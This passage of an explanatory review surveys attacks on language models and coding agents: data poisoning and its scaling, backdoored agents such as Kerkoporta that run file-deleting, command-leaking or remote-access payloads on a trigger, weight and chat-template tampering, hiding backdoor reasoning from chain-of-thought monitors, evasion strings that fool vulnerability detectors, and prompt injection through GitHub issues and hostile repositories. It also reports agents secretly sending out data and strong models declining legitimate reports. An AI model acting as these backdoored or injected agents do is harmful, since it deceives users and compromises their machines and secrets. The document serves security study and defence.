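where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Standard smooth models of learning predict that a is 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because a few rare examples carry a great deal of influence.

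More clean data helps with this kind of damage, as it does under Kearns and Li's malicious-noise bound. It may do little against a backdoor, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text. Another billion clean tokens improve the model's general predictions but contain almost nothing that contradicts the link between trigger and payload.

This explanation doesn't account for every result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on code summaries, an attack with 20 poisoned functions nearly stopped working when the clean data grew by half, which isn't what we would expect from Souly and colleagues' formula. Perhaps 20 was close to a threshold, like the one between 100 and 250 documents, where small changes in training determine whether the attack works.

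The agent experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes either. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with rare-string triggers into the training data of all three model sizes, using more clean data for larger models. The share of prompts with at least one success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. With only one model of each size, random variation could explain the jump. Even at the full dose, the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% of prompts across the three otherwise identical middle-sized models with ordinary-path triggers.

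The number of poisoned samples is therefore the better starting point for judging a backdoor with a rare trigger and a simple payload, but no formula yet gives the number needed for a new payload.

### Poison that doesn't contain the payload

All these attacks put the payload into the training data, where a filter might find it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a payload that isn't in its training data. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained a model on their data, so the payload was a harmless secret response to a secret prompt.

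Their method begins with a model similar to the target. The attacker calculates the gradient for the secret, which is the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push the weights. The attacker then searches for different text that pushes the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos( gradient from the secret, gradient from the poison ).

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. Training a model on enough of this text changes its weights roughly as training on the secret would, even though the poison and the secret share no phrase.

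Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. In the largest model, so many of the secret tokens appeared among the 20 most likely predictions that the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 10^55, which is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned from the poison. This result doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever outputting it.

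The poison was also easy to spot because it read as a jumble of words. In the 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier*, a standard quality filter rejected all of it. The secrets were random tokens and the models had no later training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether indirect poison could make a coding agent write a particular flaw. But it does show that searching the training data for the payload can't rule out a backdoor.

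### Larger models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than Kimi K2.5, which has about 77 times as many weights as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained. Whether larger models are easier or harder to poison therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed.

In the agent experiment, larger models were much more vulnerable. With stated rules and ordinary paths, the attack succeeded in 0.7% of attempts on the smallest model, 10.9% on the middle one and 50.9% on the largest. Bouaziz and colleagues' larger models also learned the secrets better. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable only to the payload that repeats the prompt.

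*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by contrast, found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poisoning's effect in larger models. The experiment added text to public discussions in the training data to make models favour one of two competing names. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every model size. Afterwards, the model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

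Unlike a backdoor, this poison had no trigger. It changed answers to ordinary questions, which clean fine-tuning can affect directly, whereas clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. This difference might explain why the two trends diverge, but no experiment has compared them under the same conditions.

Few outside the largest developers could afford to settle the question at full scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors in their big training runs and report what happens to them. Some open models already allow this kind of study. The Gaperon models have backdoors from pretraining that switch their output to French or German, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training away one of them also removed the other.

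### Access and quantity

Anthropic cautions against alarm over its own result. It argues that the main limit on attackers has always been getting their examples into a developer's training data, rather than writing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

Writing 420,000 tokens of gibberish is easy. Getting them through data collection and filters is harder, and Zhang and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all bypassed those steps by placing the poison directly in the training set. Evidence on whether poison would get through is mixed. A standard filter caught all the poison from *Winter Soldier*, but according to Hu and colleagues, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

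Even for an attacker with guaranteed access, one long page may not be as good as 250 short ones. Hu and colleagues' models process text in passages of 4,096 tokens, which would split a page of 420,000 tokens into about 103. If a backdoor needs many separate adjustments to the weights, as Souly and colleagues suspect, packing the poison into fewer passages could weaken the backdoor. A filter could also discard the whole page at once.

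The amount of poisoned data needed for the attacker's command is itself an obstacle. The attack worked half the time with 100 million poisoned tokens spread over roughly 500,000 documents, which is too much to hide in one web page.

Filtering multiplies the number of poisoned documents an attacker must publish. Suppose a developer's filter removes a random 99% of them. An attacker who needs 250 in the training set must publish about 25,000, which one person with a language model could manage, while an attacker who needs 500,000 must publish about 50 million.

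## Experiments on coding agents with tampered models

An attacker who trains the model doesn't need to get poisoned data past a developer's filters. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues took the role of such an attacker and trained language models to write secure code normally but vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year.

Syros and colleagues report that the behaviour persisted through later alignment training, which is supposed to teach a model to behave well. The security blog flyingpenguin points out in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* that the behaviour persisted most in the largest models. It probably survived because alignment training, like the clean data in the pretraining experiments, seldom includes the trigger.

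*Sleeper Agents* showed that a planted behaviour can last. The attacker controlled the training, so the experiment did not show that an outsider could plant such a behaviour. The models also only wrote the vulnerable code, so any harm depended on someone using it.

### What changes with an agent

A coding agent's harness carries out the model's tool calls, often with all the user's permissions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to list the unfinished tasks noted in a project's comments. The agent searches the files, and one of the results contains a trigger. A backdoored model can then make two tool calls, one that continues the search and one that gives the attacker access to the computer. The harness runs both. The agent's final reply lists the unfinished tasks and doesn't mention the second call.

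The user in this example typed nothing unusual. In *BadAgent* (2024), Wang, Xue and colleagues had already distinguished triggers in the user's request from triggers in a tool's output. They fine-tuned agents on poisoned transcripts and found that attacks could have a high success rate when only a small share of the data was poisoned, even after further fine-tuning on clean data. Another 2024 study, *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, found that a poisoned agent could misuse a tool partway through a task and still give the expected answer at the end. Syros and colleagues also cite *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2026), on backdoors in the AI supply chain, as evidence that further training on good behaviour doesn't reliably remove them.

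The agents in the two 2024 studies wrote their actions as ordinary text, which a particular program had to interpret. Modern harnesses accept tool calls in a fixed, structured format. They are also easier to swap, so an attacker who publishes a model can't know which harness the victim will use.

### Kerkoporta

Syros and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Microsoft, designed *Kerkoporta* for these newer agents. They backdoored two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They tested the models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi.

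The three payloads each did a different kind of harm. One deleted the project's files, which ended the task. Another installed a hook that sent every command run on the machine to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the machine. With the last two, the agent continued its work normally.

The training data began as about 2,400 transcripts of a larger Qwen model solving coding tasks correctly. The researchers made poisoned copies of some of them, inserting the trigger, a meaningless string, into the result of a tool call and the payload into the model's next turn. For each poisoned copy, they also added a matching transcript without the trigger or payload, because otherwise the model might learn to produce the payload after any tool result of that type.

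Syros and colleagues describe their two main doses as poison rates of 25% and 50%, but they measure these against the original clean transcripts. As a share of everything the model trained on, the larger dose is

1,200 ÷ (2,400 + 1,200 + 1,200) = 25%,

and the smaller one, 600 poisoned transcripts, is about 17%.

Both doses worked 86% to 100% of the time on new tasks from the same collection. A harder test gave the agent an ordinary job in each of five public repositories that weren't in the training data. Average success rates were 33% to 63% with 600 poisoned transcripts, depending on the model and payload, and 84% to 95% with 1,200. With 240 or fewer, the attack never worked on the new repositories, although the researchers tried these low doses with only one payload.

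Syros and colleagues note that researchers have tested backdoors almost exclusively on inputs resembling the training data. Success rates from these tests may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in an unfamiliar project.

The success rates also leave out runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. The highest average on the new repositories before any further training was 94.8%, for the smaller model with the command-leaking payload. In that test the agent encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs and the payload worked in 85 of them, so an attacker who had planted the string in those repositories would have succeeded 85% of the time.

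False triggers were rare. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and dose, none occurred in 100 clean runs. The twelfth had five, all in the same repository. However, zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would soon expose a backdoor in a widely used agent.

### Reasoning that mentions the backdoor

Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned transcripts, the reasoning includes statements that the model has noticed the trigger and will produce the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed those statements, the attack's success rate on the new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

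The larger model still produced the payload 61% of the time on tasks like those in its training data. It had evidently learned some association, but the association did not carry over to other projects.

The attack as tested therefore leaves a clue for anyone who reads the model's reasoning, though future versions may not. Syros and colleagues cite *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring through Model Poisoning* (2026), by some of the same researchers, in which a model learned to produce the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked innocent. They suggest that the same gradual training could hide the reasoning in *Kerkoporta*, but they haven't tried it on coding agents.

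### A tampered model that scores well

Fine-tuning planted the backdoor but made both models worse at ordinary coding. The attacker then used reinforcement learning to recover some of the lost performance. The table shows average scores on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of coding tasks done in a command-line terminal, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported on GitHub. The attack success rates are for the command-leaking payload on the new repositories.

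| | Original model | After poisoned fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion weights** | | | |
| TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| Attack success rate | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| **9 billion weights** | | | |
| TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| Attack success rate | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

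Much of the initial drop in performance came from the agents running out of time. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger model's timeouts doubled from 46 to 92. Syros and colleagues think both models picked up longer reasoning from the model that produced the transcripts. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate finished work from another source, and a small model may lose some of its own skill in the process. The poison may not have caused the drop, since in earlier work the researchers cite, fine-tuning models of this size on clean data lowered scores by about five points.

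Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead. Here the model tried each task several times, and training favoured attempts in proportion to

advantage = score of this attempt − average score for the task.

The practice tasks didn't contain the trigger either, which probably explains why the training hardly affected the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues argue that victims could have a direct incentive to choose the tampered model, because it can outperform the original. In their results, the smaller tampered model beat its original on TerminalBench-Lite but scored two points below it on SWE-bench Verified. The larger one scored below its original on both. If runs that timed out are excluded, the larger model also beats its original on TerminalBench-Lite, 57.8% to 51.3%, but users would probably count timeouts against a model when choosing one.

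The repair training and the benchmarks also used the same harness, so practice with it could account for some of the gain. A clean model with the same practice might have improved just as much. But someone comparing downloads wouldn't have that clean model and would see only a score higher than the original's.

### Moving between harnesses

The researchers used Claude Code to record the poisoned transcripts. When they ran the smaller model in Pi, which has a similar tool for running commands, average success fell from 97% to 74%. In Codex, where the model had to write the same command in a different form, it fell to 37%. For the larger model, average success fell from 91% to 77% in Pi and 63% in Codex.

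An attacker can also limit a backdoor to one harness. The researchers trained versions in which the trigger worked only if the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. With the tool, the payload succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger. The success rate was zero for both models without the tool or in Pi. A company that tested such a model in a different harness from the one its programmers use could miss the backdoor, even if it knew the trigger string.

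All these tests let the agent work without human approval. Syros and colleagues excluded settings where a person steps in during the task, so their success rates don't measure how often a user would notice the malicious command and refuse it. They also kept the tampered models private for ethical reasons, so no one knows how many people would have downloaded them.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft published a related warning, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026), about how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the post's five named authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two works are not independent confirmation of each other.

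### How cheap it can be

*Kerkoporta* needed more than a thousand poisoned transcripts for its best results, but several informal demonstrations have used far fewer examples. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for Semgrep, a code-security company.

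*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a two-step experiment by Paxton-Fear. She first taught a model a new style of formatting code, which it kept using even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The behaviour carried over to new requests and unfamiliar subjects, and she found larger models easier to change than smaller ones.

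Ten examples is very few, given that 240 poisoned transcripts had no effect in *Kerkoporta*'s unfamiliar repositories, but the tasks were quite different. Paxton-Fear's model had to learn a general coding habit, whereas *Kerkoporta*'s had to spot a string somewhere in a long session and respond with one exact command. If her model wrote the flaw whatever the request, as Antipov's account suggests, the flaw had no trigger and wasn't a backdoor in the strict sense. A flaw that appears everywhere is easier to teach, but also easier for a security scanner to find. Antipov gives no success rate and no comparison with the unmodified model, so the demonstration is better evidence of how little the attack requires than of how reliably it works.

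An earlier demonstration, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, made a model act as if its instructions always included an order to add a malicious script to web pages. This took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the model otherwise behaved much like the original. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada found it similarly easy to make five open-weight models with different architectures insert malicious code into particular codebases.

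David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, applied the idea to an agent. Antipov reports that when Kaplan's model worked on drug development, it stole data and sent it out through its email tool without telling the user. The behaviour was already in the weights, so the attacker didn't need to plant a malicious instruction in a document or website.

These are mostly single demonstrations rather than controlled experiments, and some of the people behind them work for security companies. Still, they all indicate that an attacker doesn't need a large budget to tamper with an open-weight model. *Kerkoporta* suggests that it takes considerably more work to make a tampered agent both reliable in unfamiliar projects and good at its job.

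### Editing a few neurons

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training, by editing a model's weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such technique, Lazarus, which requires changes to fewer than ten of a model's neurons. This is tampering but not data poisoning, because the attacker adds no training examples.

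A neuron in a language model combines its inputs and, if the result is high enough, passes a signal to the rest of the network. Some neurons are dormant, meaning they rarely activate, so changing them has little effect on ordinary work. The Microsoft researchers reprogrammed a few dormant neurons to detect a trigger and push the model towards the attacker's command. Because almost everything else in the model stays the same, this avoids the problem that Syros and colleagues had to repair with reinforcement learning.

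In one example, a change of date triggered the agent to download and run the attacker's code during a routine task, using whatever permissions it already had. As with the year in *Sleeper Agents*, the attacker would only have to wait and wouldn't need to give the agent any unusual input. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

The attacker does need write access to the stored weights. Microsoft says a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide this access. A company that trains its own model on carefully checked data could still end up with a backdoor if someone alters the file afterwards. Microsoft hadn't seen any attackers use the technique. Pogorelec's account shows that the edit works, but gives no success rate or false-trigger rate to compare with *Kerkoporta*'s. It also doesn't show how well the edit would survive further training by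 the victim.

Attackers may no longer need a specialist to find the right neurons, because AI agents can now edit a model's weights for them. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Bagchi (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 to backdoor models that process images and text. The agents inspected the weights, edited them and designed triggers too faint to see in an image. The attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in content moderation and 78% to 100% in reading text from images, and the models remained as accurate on clean inputs. These weren't coding models, though, and a coding agent must make a much longer series of decisions than an image classifier.

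### Hidden instructions in the packaging

A chat-template attack alters a model's chat template and leaves its weights unchanged. The template is a small program, distributed with the model, that converts a conversation into the single sequence of tokens the model expects. It marks which words come from the user, which from the model and which from the system's instructions. The software that runs the model executes the template on every request.

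Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added a few lines to this program. If T is the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's hidden instruction, the altered template T′ works like this:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The model receives π as a system instruction, which it has learned to give high priority. The user never sees π. The attacker changes no training data or weights, so this too is tampering without data poisoning. It resembles prompt injection, except that the attacker packages the instruction with the model instead of putting it in something the model reads during a task.

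This design gives the attacker unusually precise control. Without the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same input as from the clean template, so the tampering can't cause a false trigger. A trained backdoor can only approximate this precision. The attacker can also pick a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. One hidden instruction told the models to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 15% on average when the trigger phrase was present. The phrase made little difference when the template was clean. Another instruction told the models to include the attacker's web address, which they did about 90% of the time when the address was to be visible, 81% when it was to be hidden in the page's code and 67% when it was to be encoded.

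In the test closest to ordinary software development, the researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran the model in the agent platform OpenHands. They first asked it to build a web application, and the code contained nothing suspicious. They then used the trigger phrase when they asked it to make the application ready for production. The agent reorganised the project and updated its documentation, but it also added a script from the attacker's server to the web page and didn't mention the script in its explanation. When someone opened the application, the script stole login credentials, including a token for the developer's programming environment.

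The researchers ran only five trials with the trigger and five without. Even five successes in five trials would be consistent with a true success rate of about half, so the case study shows what can happen but is too small to establish how often it does.

Results varied more in larger tests of tool-using agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and only 19% with Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model often focused on the user's task in its reasoning, or ran out of room before finishing. Fogel and colleagues call this an artefact of how the model reasons rather than a safety property. That is reasonable for the runs that ended early, but a model that keeps to the user's task has still resisted the attack.

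The attack's success therefore depends on whether the model follows the hidden instruction. A backdoor in the weights doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker trains the model to produce the payload or builds it into the weights directly. A template backdoor is also written in readable text, and anyone can remove it by replacing the template with the original developer's version. But the added lines are easy to overlook in a template that may have hundreds, and Fogel and colleagues report that their altered files passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models.

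### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Access needed | What changes | Data poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned agent transcripts | A way to get them into the victim's fine-tuning set | The victim's weights, through the victim's own training | Yes |
| *Kerkoporta* | Control of a model's training, and a victim who downloads the result | Weights, through the attacker's training | Yes, in the attacker's own dataset |
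| Lazarus | Permission to overwrite stored weights | Fewer than ten neurons | No |
| Chat-template backdoor | A victim who downloads a repackaged model | A few lines of the template | No |

The first row is the most open to outsiders, since developers sometimes train on transcripts that other people have published. *Kerkoporta*'s results also transfer least well to this case, because Syros and colleagues chose the training method, balanced each poisoned transcript with a clean twin and repaired the model afterwards. Someone who only contributed transcripts to a public collection could supply the twins but could not choose the training method or repair the model, and their transcripts would be unlikely to make up a quarter of the data.

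The other attacks depend on how people obtain their models. Security specialists disagree about how much protection the original release offers. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (Semgrep, 2026) argues that open weights provide little reassurance, because an expert can take apart an ordinary program to learn what it does, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a model. flyingpenguin replies that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, or fingerprint, so users who insist on the original developer's file and check its hash won't receive the altered one by accident.

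This is a good answer to *Kerkoporta* for people who want the original model, but many need a compressed copy that fits on a smaller computer. Developers usually publish their models at full precision, and Fogel and colleagues point out that volunteers then produce most of the compressed copies. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for these copies, which packs the weights and the chat template together. Compression changes the file, so its hash can't match the original's even if the person who made the copy was honest.

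A matching hash also doesn't rule out tampering if the attacker altered the model before anyone calculated the hash. That could happen with Lazarus if someone broke into the developer's storage. Detecting the change would then require comparing the model with an earlier, untouched copy.

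## Experiments with adversarial inputs to finished coding models

An attacker who controls what a model reads can make it fail even if no one has tampered with its weights or chat template. In an evasion attack, the attacker disguises code so that a model checking for bugs or malware doesn't flag it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a repository, issue or web page to make a coding agent follow them.

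### Disguised code

Evasion works because the same program can be written in many ways. A compiler ignores comments and treats a variable called `total` like one called `x7`. Editing comments, renaming variables or adding code that never runs therefore doesn't change what the program does. But a language model processes all of these edits as text, so any of them can affect its assessment of the code.

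In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) saw signs that comments can affect vulnerability detection even in code that nobody had disguised. Llama 3.1 8B found 1,552 vulnerabilities in ordinary functions and 1,685 after they removed the comments, although the flaws were the same.

For their main experiment, they asked six models to judge 5,000 vulnerable functions written in C and C++. They then edited the functions that each model had correctly flagged, using five kinds of edit. One renamed a variable, and the others added a comment, an unused macro, a switched-off block or a branch that can never run. Each edit contained a short string, σ, that the researchers had chosen by maximising the average of

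log p(benign | x with σ) − log p(vulnerable | x with σ)

over ten vulnerable functions x, where p is the probability the model gives to each verdict. This is close to the search that Chen and colleagues used to find natural backdoors. It requires a model's weights, so for closed models the researchers found a string on an open model with 14 billion weights and reused it unchanged.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged before editing | Of these, missed after at least one edit (string from another model) | Missed after at least one edit (string made for this model) |
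|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 31.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion weights | 99.0% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 22.4% | 99.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | – |

A function counts as missed if any of the five edits worked, so an attacker who could submit only one version would succeed less often. The best single edit hid 71.6% of the flaws that GPT-4o had found and 28.1% of those that GPT-5-mini had found. Random text in a comment changed 13.2% of the verdicts, while an optimised string of the same length changed 91.5%.

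Some of these detectors were poor even before the attack. CodeAstra flagged 69% of the vulnerable functions but also about 70% of the safe ones, so its verdicts were no better than guesses. Its collapse shows how easily wording can change its answers, but the attack removed little protection. GPT-5-mini, the hardest model to fool, flagged 54% of the safe functions. The researchers also didn't run the edited programs to confirm that they behaved as before, and many of the strings look odd enough for a style checker to flag.

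Newer reviewers that can run the code seem harder to fool. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that misleading comments got vulnerable code past Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 in only 1.3% of cases, while the strongest attack that changed only the code succeeded in 20.8% and 15.7% of cases, respectively. Those comments were persuasive prose rather than optimised strings, so the gap between the two studies doesn't reliably measure progress.

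Sun and colleagues also tried a comment that imitated the detector's answer format and gave the verdict as "benign". This changed 55% to 99% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The comment is a simple prompt injection because it supplies the answer instead of disguising the flaw.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably distinguish them. Anyone with a GitHub account can add to that material by opening an issue, which is a bug report or request. The issue can include an HTML comment, which GitHub keeps in the raw text but does not display. A maintainer then sees an ordinary bug report, while the agent that sorts bug reports also receives the attacker's instructions.

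Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text of this kind. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The attacks were often carefully aimed. Twenty-four addressed the kind of agent the project ran, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal passwords or other secrets. Eight attacks were meant to forge the agent's verdict, for example by getting it to record that someone had already checked a report.

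Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 items to five current models in simulated agents, which recorded tool calls without executing them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed them in eight cases (19%), including half of the attempts to forge a verdict. Luna's result may matter most in practice, because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, fast model.

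The stronger models' resistance also kept them from doing some of the legitimate work. Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet gave none to 16. When the researchers removed the hidden text, those numbers fell to 6 and 4. An attacker who can't control an agent may therefore still be able to stop it from handling a report.

No successes in 43 trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because 11 of the attacks were copies of one bait issue, and each model gave only one response per item. Attackers who can keep trying succeed more often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in coding and other tasks with tools. Every model failed at least some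 of the time, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts, and the setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a newer model, Mythos 5, had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

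### A repository that looks clean

An attack can also succeed when everything the agent reads looks routine. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They asked Claude Code to set up a project from a repository they had prepared. The agent ran into an error and followed the fix in the error message, which gave the attackers control of the computer with all the developer's permissions. The developer saw only a message that the setup was complete.

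The repository never contained the harmful command. Its setup script fetched the command from elsewhere, so the attackers could replace it at any time without changing a file in the repository. A scanner or reviewer could still object to a script that downloads text and runs it, even without knowing what the text contains, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch this is too strong. A person who followed the same instructions would also have lost control of the computer, but the agent followed them unattended and treated the last step as an ordinary repair. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

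In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a similar attack works. They took 20 real repositories and altered a test or configuration file in each so that running it would send a dummy secret to a test server. They then ran OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.4, 1,920 times across four kinds of task.

| Job | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
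| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

An agent running the tests executes the altered file as part of the job, while an agent fixing a bug reads and changes selected files and may never run the altered one. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In all three, attacks succeeded most often and drew the fewest warnings when the agent ran the tests, although the overall rates varied a lot.

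Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the script had run. Very terse requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%. The paper gives two conflicting explanations: that the agent stopped sooner, and that it explored more and found the altered file.

These rates are much higher than those in Nakibly and Babo's replay, partly because the attack is different. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against AI agents, distinguishes between attacks that depend on a model following instructions and attacks that depend on code running. A model could ignore every hidden instruction and still run a poisoned test, because its user asked it to run the tests. Whether the code then does damage depends more on the harness's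 sandbox and permissions than on the model.

### Compared with poisoning

| | Data poisoning | Evasion | Prompt injection and hostile repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way into the training data, or a victim who downloads the attacker's model | Permission to submit code for review | A place to put text or code that an agent will read |
| Main cost | Producing the examples and getting them into training | Computing time to find a string, which the attacker can then reuse | Writing a message or preparing a repository |
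| Possible victims | Users of the model who set off the trigger | People who run the code that got through | People whose agents read the text or run the code |
| After removal of the hostile text | The backdoor stays in the weights | The reviewing model is unaffected, but accepted code may remain | The model is unaffected, but stolen secrets and installed programs remain out of the user's control |
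| Traces | A change in the weights, and perhaps examples in the dataset | The disguised code | The hostile text, and any record of the agent's actions |

Attacks on finished models can take little computing time or money. Finding a string for one kind of edit on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model took about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a string from a smaller model could be reused without a new search. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, running the code-only attack on 159 targets cost $421, or about $13 per success against Sonnet 5. The attacker can also see whether an attempt has worked and try again. Someone who poisons public data has to wait for a developer to collect it, train on it and release the model, and may never learn why an attack failed.

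Poisoning makes up for this with its wider reach. A backdoor in a popular model could affect companies that have never heard of the attacker's repository. An injected instruction affects only the agents that read it, which may be many if the attacker takes over a well-known project.

The other major difference is how long the attacks last. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that end within a single call to the model, attacks that last for a session, attacks that carry over to later sessions through the agent's stored memory, and attacks that stay in the weights or training data. Most prompt injections are short-lived. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden text, GPT-5.6 Luna no longer performed any of the attackers' actions. By contrast, deleting a poisoned file from the web does not change a model that has already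 trained on it.

Some agents blur this distinction because they rewrite their own tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) gave such agents poisoned practice tasks that encouraged an unsafe way of loading settings files. The agents kept using it in later tasks where the safe way would have been enough. On one of the three agent systems, a more specific backdoor didn't carry over with either model tested. As in the fine-tuning experiments, general unsafe behavior seems easier to plant than a specific backdoor.

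Hidden instructions leave evidence that an investigator can read, unlike a backdoor in the weights. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo had found were still online and intact, some of them months old. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the text. Several maintainers had closed the issue, which doesn't delete it, so any agent that opens it later will receive the same instructions. The 0DIN attack would leave less evidence, because the attacker could withdraw the harmful command, leaving investigators only the script that fetched it.

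### Combining the attacks

An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a model can activate it by putting the trigger in a file or issue that the agent reads. A meaningless string like the one in *Kerkoporta* contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect it, and training a model to ignore other people's instructions may not help. Truong-Le and colleagues note that planting the backdoor and triggering it can happen at different times and in different parts of a system, so an investigator who looks only at the repository could miss the cause. However, the attacker needs enough access to do both, and the victim must be using the backdoored model.

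Hostile text can also become training data if a developer collects raw text from GitHub that includes bug reports with hidden instructions. The attacks found so far are unlikely to create a backdoor this way. There are only a few dozen, and they differ in wording and purpose, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents with the same trigger and the same kind of payload just to make a model produce gibberish.

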